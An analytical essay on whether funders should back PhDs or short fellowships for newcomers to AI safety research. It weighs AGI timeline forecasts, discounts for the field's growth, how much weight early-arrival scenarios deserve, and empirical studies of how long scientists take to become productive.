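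In the original example, with equal credence in the three forecasts, suppose the student learns two years into the PhD whether the early forecast is right. If it is, she leaves and is immediately as productive as a trained fellow. The option to leave early lowers the multiplier from 1.26 to 1.23 counting working years, and from 1.44 to 1.38 counting readiness. If she finds out after one year, the multiplier falls to 1.21 and 1.30 respectively.

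That is a smaller gain than one might expect from perfect information. By the two-year mark, the deadline has passed in 29% of the cases where the early forecast is right, and the student can't get back the time she spent. Real news is also less clear than this. Lawsen points out that some of it will come too late, because a student who changes her mind only when AGI arrives can no longer switch.

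Being able to leave a PhD may have additional value for reasons unrelated to AI. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* describes how its writer decided before starting to re-evaluate the PhD later and be prepared to quit. When the time came, the writer was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed the work would have an impact, and left. The post says this early commitment made the decision easier. It also says that many students who should leave stay, partly because quitting feels like failing and letting people down.

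A calculation that assumes students will leave whenever leaving is better therefore overstates the value of being able to leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that leaving can also upset an adviser and harm the safety community, presumably by making professors warier of future applicants. A funder could reduce some of these problems by agreeing on a review date in advance and making clear that a student who leaves for safety work hasn't let anyone down.

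### Choosing by scenario

The break-even formula needs a survival curve, and many people would find it easier to think about a few specific dates. Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, suggests a procedure for them:

1. Write down how likely you think it is that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
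3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and "~" means "approximately.") Kidd was responding to people who had come to expect AGI soon and dropped their other plans for research that might produce results quickly, often without the experience to contribute much. He wrote the post in half an hour after a few hours' thought. He allows for some blending of plans, particularly for people who want to be sure of having some impact if AGI comes early.

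A first-year student's essay, *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, makes a similar calculation. In its example, rushing into technical research produces 5 units of impact if AI comes soon and 2 if it comes later, while staying in education produces none if AI comes soon and 50 if it comes later. At even odds, staying has an expected impact of 25 units, compared with 3.5 for rushing. Rushing is better only if the chance of early AI exceeds about 91%.

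The student says that the numbers are made up. The result depends almost entirely on one of them, the figure of 50, which means that education makes the person 25 times as effective in the later scenario. If you replace it with 5, rushing is the better choice once the chance of early AI exceeds 38%. A scenario calculation can therefore seem to be about timelines when its result comes mostly from a guess about training.

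The early scenario matters to the choice between a PhD and a fellowship, because the fellow may do useful work before AI does every intellectual task better than people. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, advises PhD students in economics to plan by cases. He argues that the case where such AI arrives shouldn't have much influence on which skills they acquire, because all investments in skill will then have a low return. This is right for his readers, because he assumes that they will finish their PhDs, but it doesn't apply to people still deciding whether to start one.

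Kidd's procedure has a related gap if you follow it literally, because it counts each plan only in the scenario it was made for. For example, three dates might be equally likely, with a fellowship worth 3 units under each, and a PhD worth nothing under the earliest and 4 under each of the others. The procedure picks the PhD, because 4 is more than 3. But the fellowship is worth 9 in total across the three dates, and the PhD only 8. Scoring every plan under every date, as the student's essay does with two scenarios, would fix this.

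Several commenters on Kidd's post questioned the inputs. One, who expected AGI within five years, asked why the dates weren't 2024, 2026 and 2028, and Kidd agreed that people could choose their own. Another thought that people who pick a PhD tend to underestimate what they could do if AGI came soon, especially outside research, in governance or outreach. The same commenter noted that forecasts had kept moving earlier and suggested allowing for them to move earlier still. A third thought that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful. This commenter had seen a few people contribute within their first year, though most of them had a background in machine learning.

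Another worry is that if most newcomers followed the same advice and did a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime. In the post, Kidd asks readers to consider this, though a funder is better placed to act on it.

One objection would remain even with better numbers. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but a commenter pointed out that the plan you follow affects what you learn before you revisit it. Someone certain of the date has no reason to choose a plan that would reveal more about AI timelines, or about how much they could contribute under a different date. People who plan as if they were certain will therefore tend to leave out short experiments, such as trying research for three months before committing to five years of it.

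## Whether early-arrival scenarios deserve extra weight

The break-even multiplier gives a year of safety research in 2027 the same weight as one in 2035. Benjamin Todd objects to this. If he is right, a funder should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would suggest, and the disadvantage of long training is greater than the deadline alone implies.

### Which work to do early

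In July 2014, when most forecasts still put human-level AI decades away, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gave one reason to do such work later and four to do it sooner.

The reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help (nearsightedness). Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discovers that AI wasn't the most important risk, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it plausible that nearsightedness gave specific research done in 2014 less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

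His reasons for starting sooner apply to different kinds of work:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists, it gains more by finding out early.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who is going to get a university degree should get it early in their career, because they then have more years to use it.
- **Growth.** Someone who recruits others, who recruit others in turn, might turn one hour of work into a hundred later hours.
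- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth is up. If safety research also has many stages that depend on each other, a crowd of researchers who arrive at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

On this account, a PhD belongs early because it is self-improvement, and so does a fellowship if its graduates go on to train others. Direct research belongs later, except for work that has to be done in sequence. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work.

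Funders who accept all of this can still disagree about which stage the field has reached. In 2014, Ord relied on surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has an unconditional median of around 2057, which is about as far from 2026. A funder who trusts the panel can therefore follow Ord's advice almost unchanged, while one who trusts Kokotajlo would conclude that it is time for specialist work.

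### What growth in the field costs a PhD student

Todd quantified the growth argument in his comment under *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year. If transformative AI came soon, he expected the community to still be growing by 10–20% or more a year when the danger arrived. He concluded that an extra year of labour now was worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years from now.

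Growth of 10% a year for ten years multiplies a field by 2.6, and growth of 20% multiplies it by 6.2. So Todd's range doesn't follow from 10–20% growth, and a factor of 10 would take about 26% a year. Growth that starts at 40% and then slows could produce his range. If the rate falls in equal steps to 10% in the tenth year, the field grows about ninefold, and if it falls to 20%, nearly fourteenfold.

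A bigger problem is that the field's growth doesn't directly measure how much less each new researcher adds. Todd's figures were for community building, where early recruits bring in later ones. A doctoral student running experiments may not recruit anybody. For research, the argument has to be that people take the best problems first, leaving less valuable ones for newcomers. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, Todd's growth rates give factors of 2.6 to 6.2. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the field's size, they give 1.6 to 2.5.

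If the value of a person's work does fall in proportion as the field grows, and the field grows by 15% a year, then each year of delay divides that value by 1.15. Someone who does a five-year PhD instead of a three-month fellowship finishes 4.75 years later, which divides the value of their work by 1.94, before counting any effect of the deadline.

| Median arrival of transformative AI | Break-even multiplier, deadline only | With 15% yearly loss | With 15% yearly loss, counting work during the PhD and the fellow's slow start |
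|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years away | 2.28 | 4.4 | 1.50 |
| 12 years away | 1.32 | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| 24 years away | 1.15 | 2.2 | 1.25 |

A yearly loss of this size is as damaging as a deadline with a median five years away. Neglectedness therefore matters more than the deadline for anyone with a later median, including Ord and the panel. People who argue about PhDs by comparing forecasts may be focusing on the smaller effect.

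The last column uses the same invented half-output figures as before. The student now does some of the work while the field is small, so the large multipliers mostly disappear. Growth in the field is therefore another reason for a funder to ask what a student will work on.

Lawsen replied to Todd that research leads' work may become more valuable as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior people who need direction. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned that some work becomes more valuable as transformative AI gets closer. This matters a lot for PhDs, since the main argument for them is that they produce research leads. If leads stay scarce while fellowships bring in many juniors, a discount of 15% a year is too harsh for a future lead's work, and the right rate could even be zero. The 15% rate is not too harsh for a PhD graduate who ends up doing the same experiments as a former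 fellow.

Todd also argued that ten people working for ten years would achieve far more than 100 people working for one. That favours starting soon, but it counts less against PhDs than it seems to, because a doctoral student who spends five years on one line of safety research is doing this kind of sequential work, while a fellow who changes topic with every new job may not be.

### Giving more weight to early scenarios

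Others give extra weight to whole scenarios based on a person's leverage in each one, meaning how much good the same effort would do if that scenario turned out to be real.

tlevin does this for the two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective. The calculation starts with when the most important decisions about AI will be made, using rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. In the example, the degree stops mattering after 2036. Up to then, someone who skips it can influence decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the other 45, which makes 63. The degree wins.

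tlevin then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because a person has more leverage in them. The person without the degree now gets 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 points, and the person with it still gets 63. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even.

There is very little evidence for the factor of three. tlevin adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and says it may be totally wrong. But the conclusion that the degree is the worse option holds for any factor above 1.2.

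Extra safety work may make more difference if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. The work is also easier to aim, since we probably know which companies will build the technology, roughly how they will do it and which politicians will be in office. A commenter replying to Ord's 2026 essay on broad timelines adds that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

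The weight early scenarios deserve also depends on how likely a funder thinks catastrophe is. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if catastrophe is unlikely, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios, so funders should concentrate on those. Effort may do more good in late scenarios if catastrophe is very likely, because those are probably the ones in which people survive. Two funders with the same timeline forecast could therefore move their money in opposite directions.

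Delaney thinks the arguments for early scenarios are a bit stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In Ord's March forecast, that percentile falls in late 2033, roughly a year after a PhD started in autumn 2027 would finish. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, it falls in spring 2029, when the student would be less than two years in. Any single date has the same faults as a median, and Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies planning for very early arrival and high-school students for later dates.

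Todd went further than Delaney. He suggested that if early, middle and late arrival are equally likely, it might be best to put 70% of effort into the early scenario and 15% into each of the others.

A funder can easily count neglectedness twice here. In the PhD example, dividing by 1.15 for each year until the work is done gives multipliers of 4.4, 2.6 and 2.2. Weighting all working years equally and dividing by 1.15 for each year until AI arrives gives the same multipliers. Applying both discounts gives 8.6, 5.0 and 4.3, which would rule out nearly every PhD because of a single argument counted twice.

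### The case for later scenarios

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the usual case for prioritizing early scenarios leaves out too much. They compare how much good effort would do if AI research were fully automated at the end of 2027, in 2035 or in 2045, without considering how likely each date is.

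More time allows a movement to build up money, people and knowledge. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's workers and donors, has grown by 10–25% a year, and they think it could plausibly continue at a similar pace for another 10 to 20 years. More time also allows researchers to work out what the real problems are, as in Ord's nearsightedness argument. But Taylor and MacAskill accept that governments and other institutions will probably do more about the risk if they have longer, which leaves fewer great opportunities for anyone else.

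Their less familiar argument is about what happens after humanity avoids an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so they estimated how good it would be for each possible AI arrival date. Each of them multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people then reason and bargain well enough to get a good outcome.

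| Estimated value of the future if there is no AI takeover (best achievable future = 1) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The middle date, 2035, is the best for both of them, 30–50% better than 2027 and 55–90% better than 2045. On these numbers, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2027 as in 2035.

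Most of the pattern comes from Taylor's guesses about politics. She thinks that if the US dominates, the risk of a coup is 22% with automation in 2027, because progress would be so fast, but 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Automation in 2045 does badly mainly because she thinks China would be more likely to gain a decisive lead over every other country (10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045), and that such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time.

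I would not rely on the exact figures, and neither would Taylor and MacAskill, who write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Taylor's figure of 0.14 for 2045 also looks wrong, because the four probabilities she lists multiply to 0.16. That would make 2035 about 75% better than 2045 on her estimates, not 93%.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. For preventing takeover, it recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on early scenarios, and that funders focus on dates nearer 2035. If AI comes early, people will be in short supply, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time available. For work on improving the future once takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on 2045.

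Funders of training don't fit neatly into this division, because they use money to produce the people who would be scarce. If AI arrives early, a grant that gets a capable person into a safety job within a year is worth a great deal, but one that does so in 2033 is worth almost nothing. The advice to look towards 2035 therefore better suits money left over after a funder has run out of good ways to get people working quickly.

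### Ord's defence of slow projects

In his March 2026 essay, Ord argues for slow projects without assuming that AI will arrive late. One example is the five-year book that keeps 80% of its expected value, and others come from his own career.

When Toby Ord began writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might be too close, but people working on those risks now tell him the book inspired them to start. In 2009 he also co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Both projects show how much slow work can achieve, but they were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded, and they began when there was more time.

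The 80% figure accounts only for the chance of finishing too late, and Ord accepts that neglectedness can matter more. Applying the 15% yearly loss as well would leave a five-year book with about 40% of its value. That discount is probably too steep for a book that recruits people, since Ord's 2014 essay recommends recruiting early, but it may be about right for a book of technical research.

Ord guesses that a slow best option stays best about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. We roughly calculated how much better a slow project has to be, assuming the median arrival date for transformative AI is 12 years away. If work loses no value as the field becomes less neglected, a five-year project has to be 1.3 times as good as one that has its effect immediately, and a ten-year project 1.8 times as good. If work loses 15% of its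 value each year, the figures rise to 2.7 and 7.2. Being several times better is easily enough for the five-year project even with this loss, but probably not for the ten-year project unless it makes the field grow.

Ord concludes that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. He thinks they already hedge strongly against early arrival and may have gone past hedging into betting on it. But he isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what the field is working on, and he is relying mostly on seeing more appeals for work aimed at early arrival than at late arrival. Another commenter on the essay disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if transformative AI came soon. Even after giving early scenarios three times the weight, tlevin wasn't sure that the field's current balance was far off.

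### Which disagreements better data could settle

Whether the field neglects slow work is partly a factual question. Large funders could classify their grants by how long each project takes to produce results. They could also measure how quickly the field is growing and how many newcomers need a supervisor, which would help settle the dispute between Todd and Lawsen. Serial depth is also a factual question, but a harder one. Someone would have to trace how important safety results depended on earlier ones and determine whether more people could have shortened the chain.

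The date of transformative AI is also a fact, though nobody can check it in time to plan around it.

Even perfect data would not settle some other disagreements. MacAskill gives a 16% chance that people with good enough values hold power in the 2027 scenario, and Taylor gives 57%. They differ partly about politics and partly about which values are good enough, and MacAskill gives some weight to the view that very few are. Choosing between preventing takeover and improving the future that follows is also a judgement about what matters.

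For a funder choosing between PhDs and fellowships, factual questions such as how fast the field is growing probably matter more than how good the future will be. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of the future's value change the comparison between 2027 and 2035 by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. If a new researcher's value falls in proportion to the field's size, finishing 4.75 years later divides that value by 1.6 at 10% annual growth and by 4.9 at 40%. A funder would learn more from a decent annual count of safety researchers than from another estimate of the future's value.

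## How long researchers take to become productive

Researchers may take six months or ten years to become productive, depending on which of four milestones "productive" refers to. Newcomers can publish a first paper long before they can do independent research, which means choosing a problem and solving it without a supervisor. The year in which they publish the most usually comes later still, but their most influential work can come at almost any time.

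In the break-even examples, people reach full productivity either when their training ends or after two years at half output, regardless of these differences. Large studies of scientific careers can replace some of those guesses with data, although most follow professors, physicists or medical researchers rather than people in AI safety.

### The first paper

Patents are good evidence of when people first produce something new. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, matched US patent records with birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. Among those whose first recorded patent came between ages 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones treats this age as a rough measure of when education ends, because the gaps between an inventor's later patents are short and haven't grown.

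Jones thinks this is because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors seem to have responded by both studying longer and specialising. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. The study describes a trend, so we can't use it to estimate what an extra year of training does for anyone. Jones also found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

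Newcomers to AI safety might become productive quickly because the field has little accumulated knowledge to learn. Physics offers some support for this. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones shows that Nobel laureates in physics made their discoveries at younger ages while quantum mechanics was replacing older theory. Their ages at discovery were lowest in the late 1920s and have risen since. Jones suggests that young physicists could reach the frontier easily in those years because the existing theory had failed.

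His patent data are less encouraging. Inventors in fields with little accumulated knowledge made their first invention at about the same age as inventors in fields with a lot. Those in fields with little knowledge specialised less, so they had apparently used the time to learn more broadly. Even if a young field allows people to start early, they may not do so.

Machine learning researchers can put a paper online as soon as they finish it. Someone who can already program and run experiments will probably have a first paper six months to a year after starting a fellowship, since fellowships last three to six months and writing up takes additional time. Coursework can delay American PhD students, so two years is a reasonable upper end. These estimates are based on how the programmes work, and some people will take longer or never publish.

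A first paper is weak evidence of what its author can do alone, because the mentor may have chosen the question, designed the main experiment and caught the worst mistakes. The paper roughly marks when the person starts to contribute under supervision. Supervised contributions are very valuable if the field has enough supervisors, but less so if research leads are scarce, as Gleave argues they are.

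### Independent research

A doctorate is the usual proof that someone can do independent research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US federal agency, surveys everyone who receives a research doctorate in the country each year. Its latest figures for computer science, in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, cover 1,772 people who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024. The median time to earn the doctorate was 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from starting graduate school and 8.0 years from finishing a bachelor's degree.

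The earlier examples used a five-year PhD, which is a little optimistic for the US. If a PhD takes 5.7 years instead, the break-even multiplier against a three-month fellowship rises from 2.28 to 2.57 when the median arrival of transformative AI is four years away, and from 1.32 to 1.37 when it is 12 years away. The 5.7-year figure also excludes students who quit.

Researchers become independent at different stages. Some students choose their own problems by their third year, while others graduate on the strength of projects their adviser designed. The order of names on papers is another sign of independence, because in much of computer science the first author leads the work and the last author supervises it. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) covers 2,453 professors in computer science departments across the US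 and Canada. On average, they moved gradually from first to last author, and the balance between the two settled about eight years after they started their first faculty job.

Even people with a PhD and a faculty job take years to move fully from doing research to directing it. The move came sooner at prestigious departments, which may give new professors more help or may hire people who were already further along. The data can't fully separate these two explanations.

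Eight years after a faculty appointment is too strict a standard, because few research leads in AI safety need to run a university laboratory. Gleave's estimate of about five years to become a research lead is more useful to funders. People with research experience from another field may need less time, and a slow PhD takes longer. Three to seven years is a fair range for reaching independent research, but it is a judgement, since degree dates and author order are only indirect signs that someone can choose a good problem.

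### Peak output

Researchers have claimed for decades that a scientist's output climbs quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. Way and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged across all the professors they studied. Publications per year rose for about five years after hiring, fell slowly for another five and then stayed roughly level.

Way and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the yearly publications of each of the 1,091 professors who had been in their jobs for 10 to 25 years. Only about a fifth followed the average pattern of a rise, a peak within ten years and a slower decline. The most common peak was in the fifth year, but some professors published the most in their first year and others in their most recent one. Some of this variety may be noise, because two lines clearly fit better than one for only a third of the professors.

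A student who finishes a PhD in 5.7 years and goes straight into a faculty job would most often reach peak output about 11 years after starting the PhD. Three years of postdoctoral work would extend that to about 14 years. For a student who starts in autumn 2027, the peak would most often come around 2038, or around 2041 with the postdoctoral work. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038.

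But funders shouldn't use this date to estimate when the researchers they support will become productive. A professor's publications increase partly because students join the laboratory, so the peak depends on the group's size as well as the professor's skill. Professors also do useful research for years before the peak. The data cover only people who were still professors in 2011–12, so they leave out those who went to companies or nonprofits, where many AI safety researchers work.

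### The most influential work

A small share of papers has most of the influence in many fields, so a funder may care more about when a researcher's best work appears than about how many papers they publish. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied this timing for 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations over ten years and noted where each physicist's most-cited paper came in their sequence of publications.

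Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones. They found the same pattern in six other disciplines, though computer science wasn't among them.

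This "random-impact rule" is about the order of papers, not years. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first because they publish most of their papers in that period.

The rule makes it fairly easy to account for a deadline. If a researcher would write 50 papers over a full career and transformative AI arrives after the first ten, there is a 20% chance that the best of the 50 is already out. The researcher can write an important paper without first reaching some stage of maturity.

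Sinatra and colleagues explain the pattern by modelling a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck, and Q is the researcher's ability to make something of a project. Q differs greatly between people. Three physicists who had each published about 100 papers had Q values of 1.49, 3.31 and 9.99. But Q hardly changes over most researchers' careers.

Paper for paper, researchers' later work does no better than their early work. This weakens the case for long training, because later papers should do better if years of practice taught people to choose better problems.

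The defenders still have some good replies. A physicist's first paper usually comes after years of university, so much of the training happens before the record begins, and an adviser may have supplied the paper's idea. However, Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a person's Q. The sample also contains only people who lasted 20 years in physics, and those who never learned to pick a problem had probably left. Finally, citations count how many other researchers used a paper, so they would miss the value of a research lead in AI safety spending a year on an important but unfashionable problem.

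The finding is more useful for choosing people than for deciding how long to train them. If Q differs several-fold between researchers and barely changes, choosing the right applicant could matter more than funding another year of training. But the error in a person's estimated Q falls below 10% only after about 20 papers, and most applicants for a fellowship or PhD have few papers or none.

There are exceptions to the rule that researchers' most-cited papers fall at random in their careers. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) finds that laureates' Nobel-winning papers don't follow it, although their other most-cited papers do. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds another exception among professors in the years around tenure, when a university decides whether to employ them permanently. Incentives may affect when people do their best-known work. Researchers who believe they have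 only a few years might attempt their most important project sooner than a physicist with a 40-year career would.

### What training changes

The results so far describe careers, but they can't show what the same people would have done with less training, because people who train for longer also differ in talent, ambition and opportunity. To measure the effect of training, a study needs an event or policy that changed people's training for reasons unrelated to their ability, or at least a close comparison group.

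Using data on 547 Nobel laureates, Jones studied those who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when one of the world wars began. They finished their highest degree about two years later than other laureates. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discovery two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the timing of discoveries.

Jones concludes that people have to make up lost training. The study suggests that time lost early can delay later achievements, but everyone in it eventually won a Nobel Prize, so it leaves out students who never went back. Universities would also have required returning students to earn a doctorate whether or not they learned much from it.

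A Vietnam War-era program for doctors is a closer parallel to a fellowship. Young American doctors could meet their draft obligation by training in research for about two years at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness (2021), in *Long-term effects from early exposure to research*, studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to the program between 1965 and 1975, comparing those who attended with those who passed a first screening but didn't get a place. Those who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards, and over their careers they published more and won more grant funding.

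The draft probably brought in applicants who would never otherwise have considered research, which makes the result more relevant to programmes that recruit newcomers. However, NIH did not admit applicants at random, and the study can adjust only for recorded differences between them. If the interviewers picked the most committed applicants, some of the doubling is due to selection rather than training. Two years in a government laboratory is also a much bigger intervention than three months in an AI safety fellowship.

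*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) provides some of the best evidence that supervision affects how doctoral students fare. In the 1930s, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome mathematics professors. Some German departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their PhD students. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points.

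These large effects suggest that a funder should care a great deal about where a student does a PhD. But Waldinger measured department quality, so the benefit may have come from several professors, not only the student's adviser. His result also doesn't favour PhDs over fellowships, because everyone he studied was doing a PhD. A fellow may also benefit from an excellent mentor.

Grants have smaller effects in studies of NIH's postdoctoral awards, which pay for a few years of research after the PhD. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, examined all applications from 1980 to 2000. An award led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. One of their methods, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above the cut-off score with those just below it, who should be about equally good.

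*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examines the same NIH awards, warns that this method doesn't fit many science-funding schemes. It works best when the score decides who gets the money, but NIH staff have some discretion over that. Jacob and Lefgren also got a similar answer from an ordinary regression, which is reassuring, but a regression can't adjust for qualities that nobody recorded.

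*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* measured independence more directly, following people who applied for these awards between 1996 and 2008. An independent career in medical research usually starts with an NIH grant called an R01. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning one by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, or about one additional independent researcher for every 16 to 22 fellows funded.

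These estimates measure the effect of winning a particular grant, which can be small even if the training is very valuable. Jacob and Lefgren suggest in an earlier version of their work, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, that researchers who miss out on an NIH grant may find money elsewhere. Many rejected applicants probably did much the same postdoctoral research with another sponsor.

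This counterfactual effect is the right thing for a funder to measure, but it depends on what else is available. Medical researchers in the US had many sources of money. The same kind of award could make a bigger difference to an AI safety newcomer who has no other way in, and a smaller one in a year when several large funders are competing for the same applicants.

None of these studies varied the length of training while keeping everything else the same, which is the comparison a funder would most want when choosing between a three-month fellowship and a five-year PhD. The available evidence supports the claim that good training and supervision are better than having neither, but not the much stronger claim that five years of training are better than three months.

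### Delays to use in the calculation

Some of these delays should be shorter in AI safety. Coding agents speed up experiments, so a newcomer can finish a first project sooner than a student could in 2011, the last year in the data on computer science professors. Faster experiments may also help people become independent sooner, because they can try more ideas in a year and see which ones fail.

Judgement probably won't improve at the same rate. A trainee can learn within hours that an experiment didn't work, but may need a year or more to learn that the question wasn't worth asking, often after other researchers have tried to use the result. Good supervision shortens the wait, but supervisors have limited time, even when faster software speeds up the trainee's work.

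The table gives time ranges, counted from the first day of full-time research training, for someone who already has the necessary technical background. The last two columns show the chance of reaching each milestone before transformative AI arrives, assuming the chance of arrival is the same every year.

| Milestone | Delay | Measured or inferred | In time if the median is 4 years away | In time if the median is 12 years away |
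|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 6 months to 2 years | Inferred from the length of fellowships and PhD coursework | 71–92% | 89–97% |
| US computer science doctorate | 5.7 years (median) | Measured, 2024 graduates | 37% | 72% |
| Independent research | 3 to 7 years | Inferred from PhD lengths and Gleave's estimate | 30–59% | 67–84% |
| Peak output, for people who become professors | 11 to 14 years | Inferred; the peak in year 5 after hiring is measured | 9–15% | 45–53% |
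| Most influential work | No typical delay | Random order measured in physics and six other disciplines; use in AI safety inferred | 16% | 45% |

The last row also assumes that a researcher starts publishing after one year and would publish at a steady rate for 30 years if nothing intervened. Under the random-impact rule, the chance that the best paper comes in time then equals the expected share of papers that come in time. Many successful scientists publish more as they get older, which would lower both figures.

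A funder comparing programmes can count the supervised work of a fellow, or of a PhD student doing safety research, from around their first paper. The funder should add the extra value of a research lead only once the person works independently, whichever route they took.

The range for independent research deserves the most attention because it is wide and matters so much to the case for PhDs. If the median time until transformative AI is four years, someone who needs three years to become independent is twice as likely to do so before it arrives as someone who needs seven. Funders could narrow this range cheaply by asking the supervisors of former fellows and PhD students, once a year, who chose the question behind the person's latest project and whether it was a good one.

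## Funding PhD students

The case for funding PhDs is that they train research leads, but most people in AI safety do other jobs. Adam Gleave wants more newcomers to do a PhD, but he thinks it isn't the best preparation for the majority of roles, including research engineering, communications, project management and operations. A funder who accepted his whole argument would still fund PhDs for only a minority of the people it supports.

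### How a PhD could produce a research lead

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues that research leads stand out because they can judge ideas well enough to build an agenda from them. He doubts anyone can learn this directly by trying to be an "ideas person". He thinks people learn it by working on many projects and seeing which ones fail.

A PhD speeds this up if the student has a good adviser. The student proposes an idea, and the adviser predicts how it will turn out and explains why. Gleave suggests that students learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors and senior students. When they start to disagree with their adviser for good reasons, they are on the way to leading research themselves. The adviser has some incentive to help, because other academics judge professors partly by how well their students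 do. The student also gets three to five years of fairly secure funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. Gleave admits, though, that many students spend the time on safe, incremental work.

Gleave thinks the alternatives to a PhD usually lack one of these ingredients. Safety nonprofits often have a fixed agenda and junior staff who may not be able to mentor well. Research assistants at universities mostly carry out other people's ideas. Independent researchers struggle to get enough of a mentor's time, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week.

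The evidence for all this is thin. Gleave believes that PhDs have a better track record than most alternatives and observes that most research leads at AI companies seem to have one, but he gives no figures. Top PhD programmes also choose people who would probably have done well elsewhere. And because the PhD has long been the default way to train researchers, most senior researchers would have one even if it had taught them little. A funder would instead want to know what share of PhD graduates become research leads. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which favours PhDs, concedes that this isn't even the most common path for graduates.

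Gleave's case also depends on the field needing more research agendas. He accepts that if current approaches to safety are roughly good enough, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them, which is mainly a job for engineers.

### The case against

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* objects to the three to seven years that a PhD takes and to the supervision. Students often work alone and may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who has many other students and isn't necessarily an expert on their topic. They find out whether a project worked only long after finishing it, when a conference accepts or rejects the paper. The writer left a German PhD programme and is less sure that these arguments apply in other countries.

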